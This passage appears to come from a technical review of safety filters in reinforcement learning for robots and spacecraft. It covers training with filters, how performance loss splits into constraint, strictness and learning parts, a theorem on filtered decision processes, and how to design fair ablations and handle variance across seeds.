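In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024; journal version in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, January 2025), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested several of these choices on a small quadrotor, first in simulation and then in flight. They assume the filter will stay on after training, so they mainly measure performance with the filter on.

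They made three changes to ordinary PPO training. First, a predictive safety filter corrects the actions, while the algorithm stores the proposed ones. The reward also loses a penalty proportional to the squared correction:

$$r - \alpha\,\|u_{des} - u_{act}\|^2$$

They tried other penalties and found that this one worked best. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws states until the filter can find a safe plan from one.

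The simulated quadrotor had to fly a three-dimensional figure-eight in 5 seconds, making 50 decisions per second. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the constraints. Each step earned up to 1 point for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The comparison agents trained without a filter, some with a constant penalty $\beta$ for each step that broke a constraint. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained every version with five seeds and tested it from 100 safe starts. The table shows averages from *Safety Filtering While Training*. The input-change column measures how abruptly the motor commands varied.

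| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input change with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, $\beta = 0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
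| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter only after training reduced the plain PPO agents' return by about 10%. Part of that loss comes from obeying the constraints. Training with the filter recovered more than half of the loss, with the best result at $\alpha = 1$. However, the advantage over the best agents trained with a violation penalty was only about 2%, and the standard deviations are around 14 points.

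Raising the penalty weight from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 10$ halved the quadrotor's input change and reduced the return by less than 2%, which may be a good trade where wear or energy matters. The policy also relied much less on the filter, although agents from every version still broke constraints when flying without it. The few violations during filtered training occurred because the filter used softened constraints so that it could always find a solution.

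They also trained agents with every combination of the three changes. Correcting the actions removed nearly all violations, penalising corrections made flight smoother, and safe starts sped up learning and improved the final return. Using all three gave the best return.

Agents that trained with corrected actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than plain PPO agents, and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer simulated steps. But each step took about five times as long when training with all three changes, because the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Reaching 200 would therefore have taken about twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps matters most where each step is slow or expensive. In a more detailed simulator used for the flight tests, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

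Those tests used new policies, trained in simulation with random variations and noise and then flown on a real Crazyflie 2.0. The quadrotor had to complete two flat figure-eights in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375, and made five flights for each version. The filter allowed for model error up to the average plus three standard deviations. The largest measured error was more than twice that limit, so the safety guarantee did not cover the outliers.

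The agents trained without a filter or penalty averaged 263.5. Training with the filter raised this to 316.1 at $\alpha = 1$, a gain of 20%. But a violation penalty without a filter reached 311.7 and produced smoother commands than any of the filtered versions. A well-chosen penalty alone therefore gave most of the improvement on hardware. The filter had a clearer advantage during training, where it reduced the share of steps in violation from 14.3% with that penalty to 6.3% at $\alpha = 1$ and 2.7% at $\alpha = 10$.

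## Telling an avoidable loss from an unavoidable one

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, the best quadrotor agents that trained with their filter scored 214.1, while plain PPO agents flying without a filter scored 222.1. A shortfall like this can come from the constraints themselves, from a filter stricter than the constraints, or from imperfect learning. A better filter or more training might recover some of the 8 points, but the rest may be unavoidable because the unfiltered agents flew through space that the constraints forbid.

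### Splitting the shortfall

Let $J^*$ be the highest return that any policy could earn if there were no constraint, and $J^*_{safe}$ the highest return among policies that never violate it. Let $J^*_{filt}$ be the highest return that any policy can earn through a particular filter, and $J$ the return that the trained policy actually earns through it. Then

$$J^* - J = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_{safe})}_{\text{constraint loss}} + \underbrace{(J^*_{safe} - J^*_{filt})}_{\text{strictness loss}} + \underbrace{(J^*_{filt} - J)}_{\text{learning loss}}$$

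None of these losses can be negative if the filter prevents every violation. If it lets some through, the strictness loss can be negative, because the policy can earn reward that no safe policy could.

Suppose a learner chooses a constant speed $v$ for a vehicle and receives a reward of $v - 0.5v^2$, which is progress minus a penalty proportional to the square of the speed. The true speed limit is 0.8, the filter caps the speed at 0.6, and the learner settles at 0.5.

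| Case | Speed | Return | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without a constraint | 1.0 | 0.500 | |
| Best within the true limit | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.020 (constraint) |
| Best through the filter | 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.060 (strictness) |
| What the learner achieves | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.045 (learning) |

The total loss is 0.125, or 25% of the best return. The constraint accounts for only 4 of those 25 percentage points, but a reader who compares only the top and bottom rows might attribute all of them to safety.

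The loss at speed $v$ is $0.5(1-v)^2$, so slowing from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers the return by 0.020, and slowing from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers it by three times as much. Whenever the return has a smooth peak like this one, a limit just below the best speed reduces the return very little, but a safety margin that lowers the limit further reduces it more per unit of speed.

Experiments rarely measure $J^*$. They usually compare a filtered agent with an unfiltered one that has its own learning loss. If the unfiltered learner in this example settled at a speed of 1.6, it would earn 0.320. The filtered agent would then appear to gain 0.055 from its filter, even though the filter would still be too strict by the same amount as before.

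Finding one safe controller that does better is enough to show that a loss is avoidable. If another controller gets more reward with the same filter, the difference is learning loss. If a safe controller gets more reward without that filter, the loss is avoidable but could be due to strictness or learning. Showing that a loss is unavoidable is harder because it requires an upper bound on the reward of any safe policy. For a small problem, a planner can compute that bound.

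The docking speed limit is simple enough for such a calculation, with time as the measure. Suppose the deputy starts at rest 100 m from the chief and flies straight in to 20 m as fast as allowed. If we ignore orbital forces and the final slowdown before docking, this takes about 255 seconds under the speed limit alone. With an ASIF, it takes about 263 seconds at a barrier gain of 0.1 per second and about 306 at 0.02. The safe set is the same in all three cases, so the extra 3% and 20% are entirely strictness loss. At a gain of 1, the loss is less than a second.

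A filter can also become too strict by generalizing from past failures. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) tested a shield that blocks behaviour resembling earlier failures. Agents trained with it earned the highest reward on most benchmarks but did worst on two, a grid world and a sidewalk task. According to the paper, the shield probably blocked useful exploration as well as harmful exploration.

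### Training inside a filtered decision process

A 2026 theorem by Oh and colleagues shows that the strictness and learning losses can, in principle, both be zero. They start with a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They then add a set of failure states and look for the highest expected return among policies certain never to enter that set.

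They then define a second process, in which every action passes through a filter $\Phi$ before it takes effect:

$$P_\Phi(s' \mid s, u) = P\big(s' \mid s, \Phi(s,u)\big), \qquad r_\Phi(s,u) = r\big(s, \Phi(s,u)\big)$$

In this filtered decision process, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent can propose any action without risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an earlier version, in which a shield removes unsafe actions from the process and the agent chooses from the rest.

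Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem makes three assumptions:

- The filter is perfect, meaning that it changes unsafe actions and no others, and it always follows the same rule.
- Every training episode starts in the safe set, which here is the largest control invariant set.
- Rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the dynamics change over time.

Under these assumptions, no training episode leaves the safe set, whichever learning algorithm is used. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

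Oh and colleagues give a short proof in an extended version of the paper. Safety holds at every step because the episode starts in the safe set and every executed action keeps it there. Convergence still holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards and fixed rules.

For the claim about returns, write $U_{safe}(s)$ for the safe actions in state $s$. The filter never outputs anything outside this set, and it passes everything inside the set unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly $U_{safe}(s)$. For any estimate $V$ of the future return, it follows that

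$$\max_{u \in U} \big\{ r(s,\Phi(s,u)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V(s') \mid s, \Phi(s,u)] \big\} = \max_{u \in U_{safe}(s)} \big\{ r(s,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V(s') \mid s, u] \big\}$$

The left side is the rule for improving $V$ in the filtered process, and the right side is the rule for improving it when only safe policies are allowed. Applying either rule repeatedly leads to the best achievable return in its setting. The rules are identical, so the best returns are equal, $J^*_{filt} = J^*_{safe}$.

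In the speed example, a perfect filter would cap the speed at 0.8. Proposals of 0.8, 1 and 5 would then all produce a speed of 0.8 and a return of 0.480, the most any safe policy can earn.

The argument also works for a stricter filter, as long as the filter passes every action that it might output. With the cap at 0.6, the possible outputs are the speeds up to 0.6, and training can reach 0.420 but no more. Ideal training therefore removes the learning loss under either cap, but only a better filter removes the strictness loss of 0.060. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* shows in a related theorem that the best return is the same whether the filter sits in the environment or inside the policy. Oh and colleagues note that this result does not involve the largest safe set, so it cannot show that the return is the best among all safe policies.

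### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The agent was a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

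They first trained a fallback policy, which tries to avoid failure, and a network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter executes the proposed action if the network's estimate is high enough and otherwise uses the fallback.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback for up to 100 steps. It accepts the action only if the car almost comes to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car stays safe.

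The agents learned with SAC. The comparison agents used either plain SAC, with episodes that ended at the first violation, or constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits total expected violations but does not rule them out. Each method ran with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

Agents with the rollout-based filter had no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either comparison method. On Goal, agents with either filter earned nearly the same return as plain SAC, and CPO reached that level only after much longer training. On Circle, agents with the rollout-based filter earned clearly higher returns than all the others, even after CPO had trained to convergence.

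These results are good evidence that a filter need not lower an agent's performance, but they can't show how much performance the constraints themselves take away. Plain SAC agents lost all their later reward when they hit something, so they too were learning to stay within the constraints. The comparison is therefore between ways of learning a constrained task. It does show some avoidable loss on Circle, because one group of safe agents earned more reward there than the other safe agents did.

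The filters also had advantages that an engineer might not have. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies, and the count of zero violations does not include that training. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks with the same dynamics and failure states, so the training need not be repeated for each task. They also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations. The rollout-based filter predicted the motion of a simulated car, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of errors in the filter's model.

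### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers the return that training eventually reaches, but not how long training takes to reach it. On Circle, the rollout-based filter made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because high speed near a wall causes many collisions during unfiltered exploration. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the direct route is often clear. They leave the general question of learning speed to future work.

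Convergence does not guarantee a good policy either. The proofs that carry over apply to idealized algorithms that explore enough, whereas a neural network can settle on a poor policy with or without a filter. Action aliasing is another possible cause. Suppose the reward is $v - 1.25v^2$, which peaks at 0.200 when the speed $v$ is 0.4, and the filter caps the speed at 0.6. The filter reduces proposals of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.6, so they all earn 0.150. Small changes to a proposal of 0.9 therefore don't affect the reward, and the learner may never find 0.4, even though the filter allows it.

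*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* demonstrates this with a quadrotor in one fixed state. After 50 updates against a learned critic, the proposed action was still outside the safe set, and the filter would not have corrected it to the best safe action. In full training runs with TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, agents with the filter in the environment converged without trouble. The paper argues that the problem depends on the critic's accuracy, since a less accurate critic is not perfectly flat and can still give the policy a gradient to follow.

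In principle, a penalty for interventions solves the aliasing problem without lowering the best possible return, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions itself. But a policy that adds random noise to its actions will sometimes overshoot a nearby limit, so the penalty can teach it to stay further from the limit than safety requires. This may explain why, in the same paper, penalties significantly improved the return of A2C, an on-policy algorithm, on a pendulum and a quadrotor but slightly reduced it on a navigation task in which the best route runs close to obstacles.

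#### Fuel and other things missing from the reward

The theorem's guarantee covers only what the reward includes. The docking reward barely depends on fuel and does not include wear, so a policy can count as optimal even if it wastes fuel or keeps firing the thrusters in opposite directions.

The inspection reward does include fuel, and the filtered agents' extra 5 m/s lowered their undiscounted return by about 0.10 per episode. Some of that may be constraint loss, because the constraints ruled out some efficient flights, such as those that would have hit the chief if the thrusters failed. The theorem guarantees the best balance of coverage and fuel among safe policies, but that balance may still use more fuel than an unsafe policy would.

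When the reward includes fuel, a stricter filter can't improve the best achievable return, even if it saves fuel. In the straight approach from 100 m, a barrier gain of 0.02 lowers the deputy's top speed from about 0.40 to 0.31 m/s, which saves roughly 0.18 m/s of delta-v. If that saving raised the return despite the extra time, the best policy under a looser filter would already fly that slowly. A strict filter can still help a badly trained agent that flies too fast.

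#### A different filter, or an imperfect one

The guarantee covers the policy and its filter together. In the speed example with a perfect filter, a policy that proposes 5 is as good as one that proposes 0.8. Without the filter, the policy that proposes 5 would have a return of −7.5 and exceed the speed limit many times over. Such dependence is an acceptable design choice only if the filter will always be there.

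The theorem also doesn't cover adding a filter only at deployment. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which covers systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour, found in experiments that agents did better with a shield during training than with one that only corrected them afterwards.

Real filters are rarely perfect. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. Its filter is a neural network that learns to make the smallest correction it predicts to be safe, and the paper states that the theorem guarantees nothing about the deployed controller. When the task combined walking with avoiding a protected region, the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered return with a safety rate of 99.95%. The missing 3% includes the constraint loss, so even a perfect filter might not recover all of it.

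The requirement of a safe start can also fail, for example when a hard push leaves a robot in a state where every action leads to a violation. The theorem doesn't apply there, and a filter that looks for the nearest safe action won't find one. Zhang and colleagues train their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. In their tests, the humanoid learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person it was protecting.

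Two further assumptions are that disturbances are bounded and that the policy observes the full state. A safe action must keep every possible next state within the safe set, which no action can do if the model includes Gaussian noise that could move the system anywhere. In Hamilton's waypoint example, the policy receives only relative positions, which don't show when the aircraft is close to the boundary that the filter enforces, so the policy may lose return even with a perfect filter and unlimited training.

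### Must filtering cost performance?

The main theoretical argument that some of the loss may be avoidable comes from Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. They showed that when a filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, the replacement is generally not the best safe action. They did not estimate how much performance is lost this way, but expected the amount to depend on the problem.

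An avoidable loss can occur when an action has just two components. Suppose a machine has two thrusters, and the ideal setting is 1 for each. The reward is $-(a-1)^2 - 4(b-1)^2$, so errors in $b$ matter more than errors in $a$. A power limit requires $a + b \le 1$. The filter picks the permitted setting nearest to the ideal, which is 0.5 for each thruster and earns −1.25. The best permitted setting is $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, which earns −0.80. The filter doesn't choose it because it weights errors in both thrusters equally instead of using the reward.

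A policy that learned the ideal setting without the filter would lose 0.45 once it ran with the filter. A policy that trains with the filter can learn to propose 0.2 and 0.8 directly, which the filter passes unchanged. The example therefore supports Gros and colleagues' warning about learning that ignores the projection, and it does not contradict the theorem.

They also propose ways to recover the loss. For Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and picks the highest, they recommend searching only within the safe set from the start. For deterministic policies, which output a single action in each state, they show that the policy gradient is generally biased if the critic evaluates the executed action but the gradient ignores the filter. Correcting the bias requires including the filter's effect in the gradient.

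Gros and colleagues prove that, for policies that choose actions at random, as PPO's does, the gradient is unbiased if the algorithm uses the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed action. PPO does this when it stores the proposed action and the reward that followed. Storing the corrected action instead violates this condition, which is another reason to expect the poor results that Hamilton and colleagues got from doing so.

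The more practical objection is that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the two work against each other and the machine oscillates. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that separating the controller from the filter often reduces performance and robustness. Oh and colleagues acknowledge such reports but call it a common misconception that filtering limits achievable performance. They suspect this belief persisted partly because nobody had proved otherwise. They reply that the policy needs no information about the filter, provided it trains with the filter in place.

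The two sides use "unaware" differently. The policies in the theorem have no description of the filter, but they train with it and can adapt to its effects. The theorem does not cover a policy that trained without the filter and so could not adapt. It is fair to call it a misconception that filtering always lowers the best safe return. The label is less fair to Gros and colleagues, whom the paper cites in this context, because they made a narrower claim and showed how to avoid the loss.

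The quadrotor results fit this reading. Training with the filter recovered more than half of the loss caused by adding it after training, so that part of the loss was avoidable, though its exact size is uncertain. Explaining the remaining 8 points would require knowing the best return a quadrotor can achieve while staying within the permitted space.

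## Designing an ablation that separates the filter from the learner

An agent that trains and runs with a filter may do better than one that never had a filter. As with the extra fuel in the inspection study, comparing only these two agents cannot show whether the difference came from the filter's corrections or from a change in the learned policy. Testing every policy both with and without the filter separates the two effects.

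### Four combinations of training and testing

The design needs one group of agents trained with the filter and one trained without it. Testing both groups both ways gives four cells:

| | Tested without the filter | Tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | Neither | Evaluation only |
| Trained with the filter | Training only | Both |

Training usually accounts for most of the computation, so the full design needs little more computing time than an incomplete one. With ten seeds per group, the same 20 trained policies fill all four cells.

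Leaving out one combination of training and test conditions can make it impossible to tell whether a gain comes from the filter or from what the agent learned. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to cross a small area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Agents trained and tested without a filter succeeded in 51.4% of 1,000 random test environments. Agents trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% with the filter running and 38.7% without it. The paper gives no result for agents trained without a filter and tested with one. If they also reached 98.8%, the filter alone could produce the whole gain, and training with it would add nothing. If they stayed at 51.4%, the filter would help only agents that had trained with it.

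A full comparison goes as follows:

1. Choose the filter, the reward, the success criterion and the comparison that will decide the question, before training anything.
2. Train both groups with the same seeds, starting states, termination rules, tuning effort and number of simulated steps.
3. Freeze every policy, including any running averages that it uses to scale its observations.
4. Draw one set of safe starting states, and run every policy from each of them with the filter on and with it off.
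5. Log the proposed and executed actions. In the unfiltered runs, also compute what the filter would have done, without executing it.
6. For each seed, calculate success, fuel, time and violations in all four cells.
7. Calculate the effects for each seed, and only then average over seeds.

Hamilton and colleagues froze the network for every evaluation, including those during training. PPO and SAC choose actions partly at random while they learn. A test can keep that randomness or, as Yang and colleagues do, use the average action, but the choice must be the same in all four cells. Otherwise, random thrusts near a limit would trigger interventions in some cells but not in others.

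The filter should also be the same in training and testing. It differed slightly in *Safety Filtering While Training*, where it minimised its correction over one step during training and over two during testing. This was a sensible engineering choice, because it made the flight smoother.

Filters that learn are harder to hold constant. Zhang and colleagues train their humanoid's filter alongside the policy. When they stopped training the policy through the filter, the policy's return fell because PPO had not adapted to the filter. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data. The ablation had therefore changed the filter as well as the policy. They also froze a finished filter and trained a new PPO agent through it, and this agent performed about as well as the original. A frozen filter is the better basis for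 a crossed comparison because both groups face the same filter.

### Three unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning from the original source code. They found three inconsistencies that favoured the safe method:

- Only the safe agents started from a restricted set of states, so the ordinary agents had to learn the task from a wider range.
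- The ordinary agents had to learn to recover from states that nothing could recover from in reality, such as a crash.
- The researchers tuned the hyperparameters of the safe method and left the ordinary one at its default settings.

When they corrected for these inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not name the studies or say how much the gains shrank, so readers cannot check that claim. But each fault is easy to look for in a new paper.

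Starting episodes in safe states can improve learning even without a filter, so an ablation should test this change separately, as *Safety Filtering While Training* does.

Termination rules are more difficult, because one rule can affect the two groups differently. If a crash does not end the episode, an ordinary agent has to learn what to do after crashing, which a filtered agent rarely has to do. But ending the episode at every violation can also be unfair. In the quadrotor experiments, this kept the unfiltered agents from converging, so their episodes were allowed to continue after violations. Those violations were mostly recoverable, such as flying outside a permitted box. Hamilton and colleagues make the same distinction for docking, ending the episode for a crash but not for speeding.

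Longer episodes also provide more training data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of one agent that spends 9,999 steps on its first episode and another that needs 100. By the second episode, the first agent may seem to learn faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Filtered agents often survive longer, so a training budget counted in episodes would favour them. The PPO docking agents all trained for the same number of steps, in 100 rounds of 10,564.

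Equal tuning can mean equal settings or equal effort. Hamilton and colleagues used the same established settings for every configuration, which shows the filter's effect at those settings. But settings originally chosen for unfiltered learning may put the filtered agents at a disadvantage. To compare the best that each approach can do, an engineer should give both the same number of tuning runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend testing each setting with several runs, checking that the best one is not at the edge of the range, and then running the comparison as a separate experiment. Using new seeds there prevents a lucky tuning run from counting as evidence.

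### A worked example from docking

Hamilton and colleagues provide results for all four cells, using PPO agents trained for two-dimensional docking with an explicit ASIF and no penalty. Each success rate is based on ten agents, each tested for 100 episodes.

| | Tested without the filter | Tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 0.371 | 0.610 |
| Trained with the filter | 0.232 | 0.957 |

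Switching the filter on for agents that trained without it adds $0.610 - 0.371 = 0.239$. Training with the filter and then testing without it changes success by $0.232 - 0.371 = -0.139$. If these two effects simply added up, agents with the filter at both stages would dock in $0.371 + 0.239 - 0.139 = 0.471$ of episodes. They actually docked in 0.957. The difference is the interaction:

$$I = S_{both} - S_{eval} - S_{train} + S_{neither} = 0.957 - 0.610 - 0.232 + 0.371 = 0.486$$

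The interaction also measures how much more the filter-trained agents rely on the filter than the other agents do. The filter-trained agents lose 0.725 when the filter is switched off, and the others lose 0.239. The difference is again 0.486.

With an interaction this large, the total gain of 0.586 from using neither the filter nor training with it to using both cannot be divided between filter and learner. If an engineer adds the filter at test time first and then trains with it, the filter appears to contribute 0.239 and the training 0.347. In the opposite order, the training appears to contribute −0.139 and the filter 0.725. Both accounts use the same four numbers. Splitting the interaction equally, which is only a convention, would give the training 0.104 and the filter 0.482.

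The breakdown of fuel use into correction, path and training effects has the same problem. It adds the filter first, so its training term contains the whole interaction.

The four cells can still answer practical questions, as long as each question specifies what happens to the filter:

| Question | Cells compared | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| The filter will always run. Does training with it help? | Evaluation only → both | +0.347 |
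| The filter will not run. Does training with it help? | Neither → training only | −0.139 |
| A policy has trained without the filter. Does adding one help? | Neither → evaluation only | +0.239 |
| A policy has trained with the filter. What if the filter is switched off? | Both → training only | −0.725 |

The agents had apparently learned to push towards the chief and rely on the filter to hold their speed. The filter intervened on 288 of the 327 steps in an average episode, and when it was turned off, the same agents broke the speed limit on 127 of 137 steps. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a better kind of adaptation, in which a policy that trains and runs with the same filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The docking agents received no penalty for overrides, so they had little reason to avoid them.

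The quadrotor results show how much a correction penalty can change the interaction. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports returns with and without the filter. Comparing its filter-trained agents with its plain PPO agents gives an interaction of about 205 points, out of a maximum return of 250, at a penalty of $\alpha = 1$, and about 22 points at $\alpha = 10$. The agents trained at $\alpha = 10$ did equally well with and without the filter, so the 22 points are what the plain agents lose when the filter is added. Neither figure isolates the effect of filtered training, because the filter-trained agents also had safe starts and a penalty that the plain agents lacked.

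### Misleading rows and columns

The docking tables also contain comparisons in which both the filter and the penalty change, which is easy to miss. Each table has one row for agents trained with a penalty but no filter, and another for agents trained with both. The unfiltered agents are penalized for violations, while the filtered agents are penalized for interventions, at a different rate.

To isolate the effect of executing the filter's output during training, the engineer can compute that output for two training groups and penalize both for the same failed safety checks. The simulator then executes the filter's output in one group and the original proposal in the other, as in one of the comparisons by Haroon and colleagues. Training with and without the penalty, and with and without the filter, then testing each policy with the filter on and off, would give eight conditions that can be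 compared in pairs differing in only one factor.

A second problem is that a column labelled "Interventions/Violations" counts interventions when the filter is on and violations when it is off. Agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter average 135 interventions per episode with the explicit ASIF on and 1.2 violations with it off. The first number is higher because an ASIF starts correcting before the deputy reaches the speed limit, not because the filter made the agents less safe. An explicit simplex filter waits until the last moment to intervene, and with it the two counts are close, at 1.0 interventions and 1.1 violations for equivalent agents. Logging both counts in every run avoids the confusion.

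Even comparing two violation counts can be misleading if the episodes differ in length. Tested without the filter, the unpenalised agents average almost the same number of violations whether they trained with the ASIF (126.8) or without it (126.5). But the filter-trained agents' episodes last 137 steps on average and the others' last 288, so the filter-trained agents are in violation for about 92% of steps, compared with about 44% for the others.

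The average return does not show the improvement in docking at all. It stays between −19.6 and −18.5 in all four cells of the worked example, while success ranges from 0.232 to 0.957. The test returns include the safety penalties even for agents that trained without them, so speeding and interventions dominate the score, and switching the filter on changes what is penalized. *Safety Filtering While Training* leaves all penalties out of its reported returns, which keeps the scores comparable.

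The docking tables have no column for fuel, so they don't show whether the extra dockings used more of it. Three of the same researchers measured fuel use in a later study, *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025), which tested three optional sensors for an inspection agent. Agents with none of these sensors had the highest success rate, 0.83, but used 13.6 m/s of delta-v. Agents with two of them, for the Sun's angle and the direction of uninspected areas, had a success rate of 0.71 and used 3.2 m/s. The two-sensor agents inspected about 98 of the 99 points on average, so most of their failed runs must have missed only a few. An engineer who looked only at success rates would choose the agents that used about four times as much fuel.

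The sensor study also shows why removing one component at a time may not be enough. It tests all eight combinations of three optional sensors, with ten seeds each and the same hyperparameters. The third sensor counts the points inspected so far. Adding it raised delta-v from 13.6 to 56.3 m/s in an agent with no other optional sensor, but lowered delta-v from 9.5 to 4.8 m/s in an agent that already had the sensor for uninspected areas. An ablation that only removed it from the full set of three would have shown just a modest reduction, from 5.2 to 3.2 m/s.

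The learning algorithm can change the result too. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains agents to fly without their filter by adding a step that distils the filter into the policy. Without that step, SAC agents collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. IQL agents, whose policy is kept close to actions in the stored data, collided in 8.0%. With the step, no version collided in the training scenario of three agents and four obstacles. These versions differed only in a harder test with 16 agents, where between 2% and 13% of episodes had a collision. If every condition in an ablation scores close to perfect, the task may be too easy to show what a component does.

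### How much the docking results vary by chance

The docking study unintentionally includes a check on its own reliability. Each of its tables covers one type of filter and includes agents trained and tested without a filter. For two-dimensional docking with PPO, these agents should perform the same in all four tables.

| Filter covered by the table | No penalty, no filter at either stage | Violation penalty, no filter at either stage | Interaction without a penalty |
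|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 0.474 | 0.683 | −0.101 |
| Explicit ASIF | 0.371 | 0.692 | 0.486 |
| Implicit simplex | 0.266 | 0.927 | 0.111 |
| Implicit ASIF | 0.198 | 0.755 | 0.484 |

Agents trained with a violation penalty range from 0.683 to 0.927, and those trained without one from 0.198 to 0.474. The type of filter cannot explain either spread. Hamilton and colleagues report 880 agents in 88 configurations, which means they trained a new group of ten for each table. They used the same list of seeds every time, so fully repeatable software would have produced the same agents. Something else must have varied, perhaps the software version or the order of parallel calculations.

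The standard deviation of the four group averages is about 0.11 with the penalty and 0.12 without it. The difference between two separately trained groups would therefore have a standard deviation of roughly 0.16. Four groups give only a rough estimate, but a gap under about 0.3 between two such groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

By this standard, the −0.139 for training with the filter and testing without it could easily be chance. The 0.239 for switching the filter on is more reliable because it compares the same agents under two conditions, which cancels much of the variation between agents. The interaction of 0.486 is larger than the noise, and a separate set of agents with the implicit ASIF gave 0.484. One table alone would be weak evidence for a precise figure. The interactions for the two simplex filters are too small to distinguish from zero.

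### Pairing episodes and counting seeds

Starting states differ in difficulty. A deputy that starts 150 m from the chief usually needs more time than one that starts at 100 m, and perhaps more fuel. If the tests with and without the filter use different starts, these differences mix with the filter's effect. To remove them, the engineer pairs the tests, running the same policy from the same start with the filter on and off and subtracting one result from the other.

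Suppose delta-v has a standard deviation of 2 m/s across starts, and the filter's effect on it has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. With 100 different starts for each condition, the standard error of the average difference is $2\sqrt{2/100} = 0.28$ m/s. With the same 100 starts for both conditions, it is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$ m/s, so an effect of 0.2 m/s becomes easy to detect.

For success, the informative pairs are those in which the outcome changes, but the two success rates show only the net change. If an agent docks from 37 of 100 starts without the filter and 61 with it, the filter may have turned 24 failures into successes and caused no new failures, or it may have turned 34 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The second case would be a reason to examine those 10 flights.

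If the environment includes random disturbances, they should come from a separate random-number generator with the same seed in both runs. When the policy and the environment share one random sequence, one extra draw changes every later disturbance, and the two runs are no longer paired.

Pairing starts does not reduce the randomness of training itself. Patterson and colleagues compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to one animal. Running one rat through a maze a hundred times shows very little about its subspecies, and a hundred test episodes with one policy likewise provide little evidence about how it was trained. For a claim about training, each seed counts as one observation.

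With $K$ seeds and $M$ test episodes per seed, the variance of the average success rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{ep}^2}{KM}$$

where $\sigma_{seed}$ is the spread between agents and $\sigma_{ep}$ the spread between episodes of one agent. If differences between individual agents caused the variation in the docking tables, $\sigma_{seed}$ is about 0.36. With 10 seeds and 100 episodes each, the first term is then 0.013 and the second at most 0.00025. Ten times as many episodes would hardly help, while four times as many seeds would halve the standard error.

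The ± figures next to the docking success rates can hide differences between agents. The entry for the filter at both stages is 0.957 ± 0.203, and 0.203 is $\sqrt{0.957 \times 0.043}$, the standard deviation of any set of successes and failures with that average. It therefore gives no information about how the ten agents differed. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would also be a mistake, because for the penalised agents without a filter it would give a standard error of about 0.014, roughly an eighth of the variation between the four tables.

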